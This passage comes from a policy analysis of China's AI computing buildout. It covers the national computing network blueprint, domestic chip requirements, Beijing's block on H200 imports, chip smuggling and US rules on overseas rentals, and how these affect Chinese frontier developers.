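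Some evidence suggests this has happened. In October 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that a computing center in Zhongwei, Ningxia, was building through the winter to meet sharply higher orders. An executive of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, which runs part of a supercomputing network in Zhengzhou, told Xinhua that better scheduling had raised utilization across the network from under 50 percent to full load. His claim is open to doubt because he has an obvious interest in reporting high utilization and full load is a suspiciously round figure.

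Construction at a new site also doesn't prove that the old ones are full. Customers may be ordering large clusters of recent accelerators while a nearby hall of older servers is half empty. Most likely, demand has absorbed most of the good AI capacity, in the west as well as the east, but much less of the capacity in general-purpose servers and small, badly connected centers.

### Approvals, monitoring and scheduling

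Beijing first responded by having MIIT apply extra review to areas with less than half their racks in use. But a rack counts as in use if it holds servers, even idle ones, so the western center could have met the standard by installing more idle machines. Local officials also have an incentive to fill racks, because they gain from visible projects.

Later policy has focused on getting more computing from existing machines. Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, attributes this focus to US export controls on advanced chips and sees it in national planning, closer oversight of local governments and efforts to move companies onto cloud services.

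The government needs to know what computing capacity exists before it can manage it nationally. A monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covers 1.37 million PFLOPS, which Wang and Wu put at about 72 percent of national intelligent computing capacity. In September 2026, conference organizers announced that a separate system, the China Computing Platform, had achieved unified national monitoring, Economic Information Daily reported. Two months later, in a communications plan summarized by Yicai, MIIT and two other agencies called for a single national platform for monitoring and scheduling, so the existing systems evidently don't yet provide one.

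Scheduling is harder than monitoring because every center has to describe its machines in the same terms and accept jobs in the same format. A user submits a job with a deadline, a budget and a chip requirement. The platform finds a center with suitable machines free, the data travels there, the job runs and the results come back. The official action plan on interconnection sets a target of standard links between public computing resources nationwide by 2028, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes for this by June 2026. "Public" means capacity that outsiders can rent, so machines that a company like Alibaba reserves for its own models don't have to be connected.

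The China Computing Platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 registered business users by September and offered over 2,000 products. The number of registrations is a weak indicator of how much work passes through it.

Fang, the computing supplier, doubts that providers should do the scheduling. He thinks customers will build their own systems for dividing work between clouds, because they care most about the cost. In his view, the state should supply the fast links and leave the matching to competition. This seems right for a large developer, which knows its own software far better than a national platform's operators could. But a hospital or a small manufacturer can't build such a system, and may benefit more from a public one.

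### The 2 trillion yuan blueprint

In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo made the computing network one of the "Six Networks", a national infrastructure program that also covers water, power grids, communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. The program is partly an economic stimulus. At a press conference in July, the NDRC's spokesman said the networks would stabilize investment and expand domestic demand (刘, 2026, *"十五五"算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). If the government wants spending soon, it may be less strict about whether new data centers are needed.

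Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes the most ambitious version of the computing network. In June, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of them. The agencies aimed to connect the country's scattered facilities by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The blueprint also includes a quota for domestic chips. Adding the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

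Nine days later the NDRC said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. In July its spokesman cited an outside estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment by 2030 and said companies would supply most of it, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发改委：机构测算"十五五"时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the larger estimate presumably includes. The NDRC's use of "companies" can also include China Mobile, which the state owns. If both figures are right, about half the investment would follow a state plan, and calling the market's role "decisive" would overstate it.

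The NDRC's statement does describe 2026 well, though. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of the year, according to 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter alone was 52.8 billion yuan, mostly for data centers and accelerators. The blueprint's two trillion yuan over five years averages 400 billion a year, which would change both who builds China's computing capacity and how much they build. It would still be far less than the leading US companies' AI spending for 2026, which Bloomberg put at $725 billion.

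In September, MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030, about four and a half times the June 2026 level. An English report on the plan, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026), says the ministry wants infrastructure with "moderate overcapacity". This is probably a poor translation of a stock phrase for building slightly ahead of demand, although "overcapacity" describes some western cities fairly well.

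The government does not appear to have published a final plan for the computing network by early December 2026. It issued the communications plan in November, and on 24 November the National Data Administration still listed the computing network as something it intended to speed up. So far the 2 trillion yuan figure, the telecoms' leading role and the 2028 date come only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said the details could change.

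## Domestic chip requirements and their effect on frontier developers

The 2017 plan aims for world-leading AI, and the Chinese developers closest to that level prefer to train their models on Nvidia's chips. But the government also wants a chip industry that Washington can't cut off, so it presses these developers to buy accelerators from Huawei, Cambricon and smaller Chinese makers.

### From advice to an import block

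In 2025, Chinese officials began by advising large technology companies not to buy advanced Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. They also urged companies not to use the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules.

In late 2025 regulators ordered new data centers that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30 percent complete, its owner had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would judge projects further along case by case, which presumably spared some nearly finished centers an expensive refit.

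This order could affect much of the private sector, because most Chinese data centers have had some state funding. One private company had to suspend a project in the northwest before breaking ground because it had planned to use Nvidia chips. However, Reuters' sources didn't name the agencies behind the order, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide. The 2 trillion yuan blueprint would also require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80 percent of core technologies such as chips.

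China's strongest measure is to withhold import approval, because this also binds companies that spend only their own money. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. Licensing in January 2026 made sales possible again, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

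Beijing kept most of the H200 chips out of the mainland. By November about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong, according to another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. They are of little use in Hong Kong because it can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At about 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s need 420 megawatts before cooling.

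Beijing has let in some foreign chips. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000, and Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by early November. In July The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference.

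### How far buyers comply

Chinese companies are buying more domestic chips, but they still want Nvidia's. Gao (2026) reported in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that domestic products took 30 percent of accelerator spending in a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, who expected that share to reach 46 percent within a year. The executives worked in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, so the survey provides little evidence about companies that train frontier models. It also measured spending rather than computing power, and domestic chips would supply less than 46 percent of new capacity if they deliver less per yuan.

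Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market is uncertain. In late 2025 the company put its current share at zero, down from 95 percent in 2022. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate of 55 percent for 2025 as a whole from Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research. Her figure probably includes chips sold earlier in the year, and perhaps some that arrived indirectly.

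Public bodies have also been buying restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan tied to restricted Nvidia processors, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis* (2026). The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities.

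The 23 billion yuan overstates what these buyers spent on chips, because it includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects were only plans. Some purchases also may not have broken Beijing's order, which covers new state-funded data centers. But the review shows that many local officials and state companies still prefer Nvidia's hardware, even when they have to get around US law to obtain it. One buyer, a research institute under MIIT, awarded a contract that included four of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Four chips provide little computing power, but MIIT is one of the ministries responsible for promoting the domestic alternatives.

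Prices show strong demand for the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

### What Chinese factories can supply

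Even a developer that wanted only Chinese accelerators would have trouble getting enough. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to a Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed.

SMIC can't easily expand or improve its output because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best chipmaking equipment. These restrictions have kept it at the 7-nanometer generation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The council calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Actual production appears lower. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts reported production of Huawei's newest chips at 750,000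 in 2026, less than 1 percent of its US competitors' capacity.

Memory is another bottleneck. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A processor running a language model has to read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory as it generates text, so it is idle much of the time if the memory is slow. The Bloomberg Intelligence report describes high-bandwidth memory as the emerging constraint in China, during a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

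Software is a further obstacle. Developers have spent years writing and debugging code for Nvidia's platform, and many are reluctant to repeat the work for Huawei's. Switching is hardest for training, where one unreliable component can stop a run that lasts weeks. Inference is easier to move, since an operator can start with a few machines and keep the rest on Nvidia.

DeepSeek's models follow this division. It trained R1 mainly on Nvidia H800s that it had stockpiled before the US rules tightened, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. It built the later V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Cambricon chips, the first time a Chinese frontier developer had co-designed a model with domestic inference hardware. This is progress for the chipmakers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Ascend chips. Beijing's reported preference for H200s in training and Chinese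 chips in inference suggests that officials see the same limit.

### Three causes of the shortage

US controls, limited Chinese production and Beijing's own restraint reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese AI companies would have computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027 (reported in 정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). About 24 percent came from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers and about 22 percent from smuggled chips.

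An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures speed in 8-bit calculations and warns that the measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates Chinese chips' performance. Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating demand, though the second method involved a good deal of guesswork.

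Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, that is roughly 1.1 million H100s, close to the Institute for Progress's share.

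The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded partly by renting the same chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule restricting this. Since 19 November, advanced chips used in data centers anywhere have required a license if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Existing services have 90 days to get a license. The agency also restricted chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

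The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's overseas rentals to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. If the rule stopped all of them and nothing took their place, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. Its total would grow by 30 percent during 2027 instead of nearly doubling. The loss may be smaller, since some data centers will get licenses and others will find ways around the rule.

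The H200 and H100 have roughly the same peak speed because Nvidia built them around the same processor. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong therefore equal about 600,000 H100s, or 13 percent of the projected 4.6 million H100-equivalents. This understates their value, because the H200 has more memory and can read it over 40 percent faster. Beijing's import block thus deprives developers of computing power equal to more than half of what they were expected to rent overseas at the end of 2026.

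Until November, overseas rentals softened the effect of Beijing's import policy. Officials could keep H200s out of China while Alibaba trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Washington has since restricted these rentals, so the import policy now hurts developers more. Beijing may also have less time to reverse the policy, because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. It is unclear what will happen to the H200s already in Hong Kong.

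In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. A B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H200 at 8-bit precision. If the estimate uses that precision, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

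These causes affect one another, so they can't simply be added together. US equipment controls are a large part of the reason SMIC can't make more chips, and the import block would matter less if Chinese factories could fill the gap. Still, US controls are clearly the largest cause, and the import block is the only one Beijing could end immediately.

### Whether protecting domestic chips is worth the cost

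Supporters of the policy reasonably argue that guaranteed buyers give Huawei and its rivals revenue to invest and give programmers a reason to write software for Chinese chips. Demanding customers also find faults that a chipmaker's own engineers would miss. Domestic production protects China against a cutoff, which can come quickly, as the events of November 2026 showed.

Domestic chip production could give China valuable protection against US controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces its controls, the US total reaches 17 times the Chinese total by 2030 with weak growth in Chinese chip production, but only five times with strong growth. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent computing power through US cloud companies,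 the US total is five times the Chinese total with weak growth and three times with strong growth. A successful domestic chip industry is therefore worth much more to China if the United States strictly enforces its controls.

But this argument for making more Chinese chips doesn't show that China should refuse foreign ones. Guaranteed demand helps producers that lack customers, but Chinese producers mainly lack capacity, with SMIC almost full and DeepSeek waiting a year for chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore argues that US chip sales would add to China's computing power without displacing domestic production. It also expects Beijing to use purchasing rules to preserve demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does.

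The risk of a US export cutoff is even a reason to import more chips, because an H200 bought today will keep working after exports stop, as DeepSeek's H800s did. If Beijing expected a cutoff, it should have filled its data centers with imported chips beforehand.

The best remaining defense of the requirements is that companies will pay to rewrite their software, and investors will pay for new factories, only if they believe demand for Chinese chips will last. Approving 600,000 Nvidia H200s might persuade both to wait. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and officials could preserve much of the confidence in demand by reserving inference for Chinese chips while letting developers train on Nvidia's. They seemed to be moving toward this in July, but approved far fewer chips than developers wanted.

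### What developers say and how far behind they are

Tencent president Martin Lau said in November that the US rule on overseas data centers "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training timelines for the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu said his company might scale back its long-term data center target.

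Both executives were talking about US policy and have good reason not to criticize Beijing in public, so their silence about the import block doesn't mean it is harmless. Their companies' orders for weaker Nvidia cards are better evidence of what they want. Alibaba also has a reason to favor the block, since it designs its own chips and in September called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

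Smaller developers are more exposed because they own fewer data centers and may have to rent from their rivals. Zhipu was struggling in November to finish GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month, according to 정. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses overseas computing power, because Chinese chips can't make up the difference.

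Nonetheless, the leading Chinese models are probably less than a year behind the best American ones. Earlier in 2026, Chan put the lag at several months or more, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

A gap of that size is hard to reconcile with the claim that chip policy has crippled Chinese developers. But it is weak evidence about the effect of forced reliance on domestic chips, because the developers have mostly avoided it. Almost half of China's AI computing power consists of rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. Grunewald notes that Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although the company disputes them.

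Comparing only the best models also misses much of the harm from a chip shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A developer can concentrate its chips on one excellent model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and serving customers. Scarcity may therefore show up first as canceled research, slow service and late releases.

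Models already on the market can't show the effect of November's rule, because their developers did most of the training before it took effect. Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of what could follow. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Slower releases alone would therefore add about three months to a single developer's average lag, even if each model were as good as before. The national gap would widen less if several developers released models at different times.

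### Overall assessments by RAND and Rhodium

In the published summary of RAND's 2025 study *Full Stack: China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI*, Chan, Smith and colleagues conclude that state support will probably accelerate Chinese AI, especially through research, talent, subsidized computing and applications. But they attribute most of the growth to private companies, and they call the allocation of AI chips among companies inefficient. With too few chips, they write, Chinese firms have to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. The import block forces firms to prioritize preparing for sanctions.

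Boullenois, Black and Caruso are more pessimistic in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), a Rhodium Group report for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms. They expect short-term industrial gains, but argue that Beijing now supports so many industries that the policy may become less effective, and that state control over finance may direct capital to worse uses. They cite falling corporate profits, weak private investment and slower growth in research spending in key sectors as signs of strain.

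Most of that evidence comes from the wider economy. It fits AI less well, since Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the quarter to September 2026 and its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent. Rhodium's observation that companies rarely leave the support system once they enter it applies more directly to chips. Huawei can sell everything it makes while Nvidia is excluded from the market, which gives it money to improve its chips but less pressure to do so quickly. Setting a date for readmitting foreign chips would restore some of that pressure, but the Chinese government could no longer keep such a promise without the US government's help.
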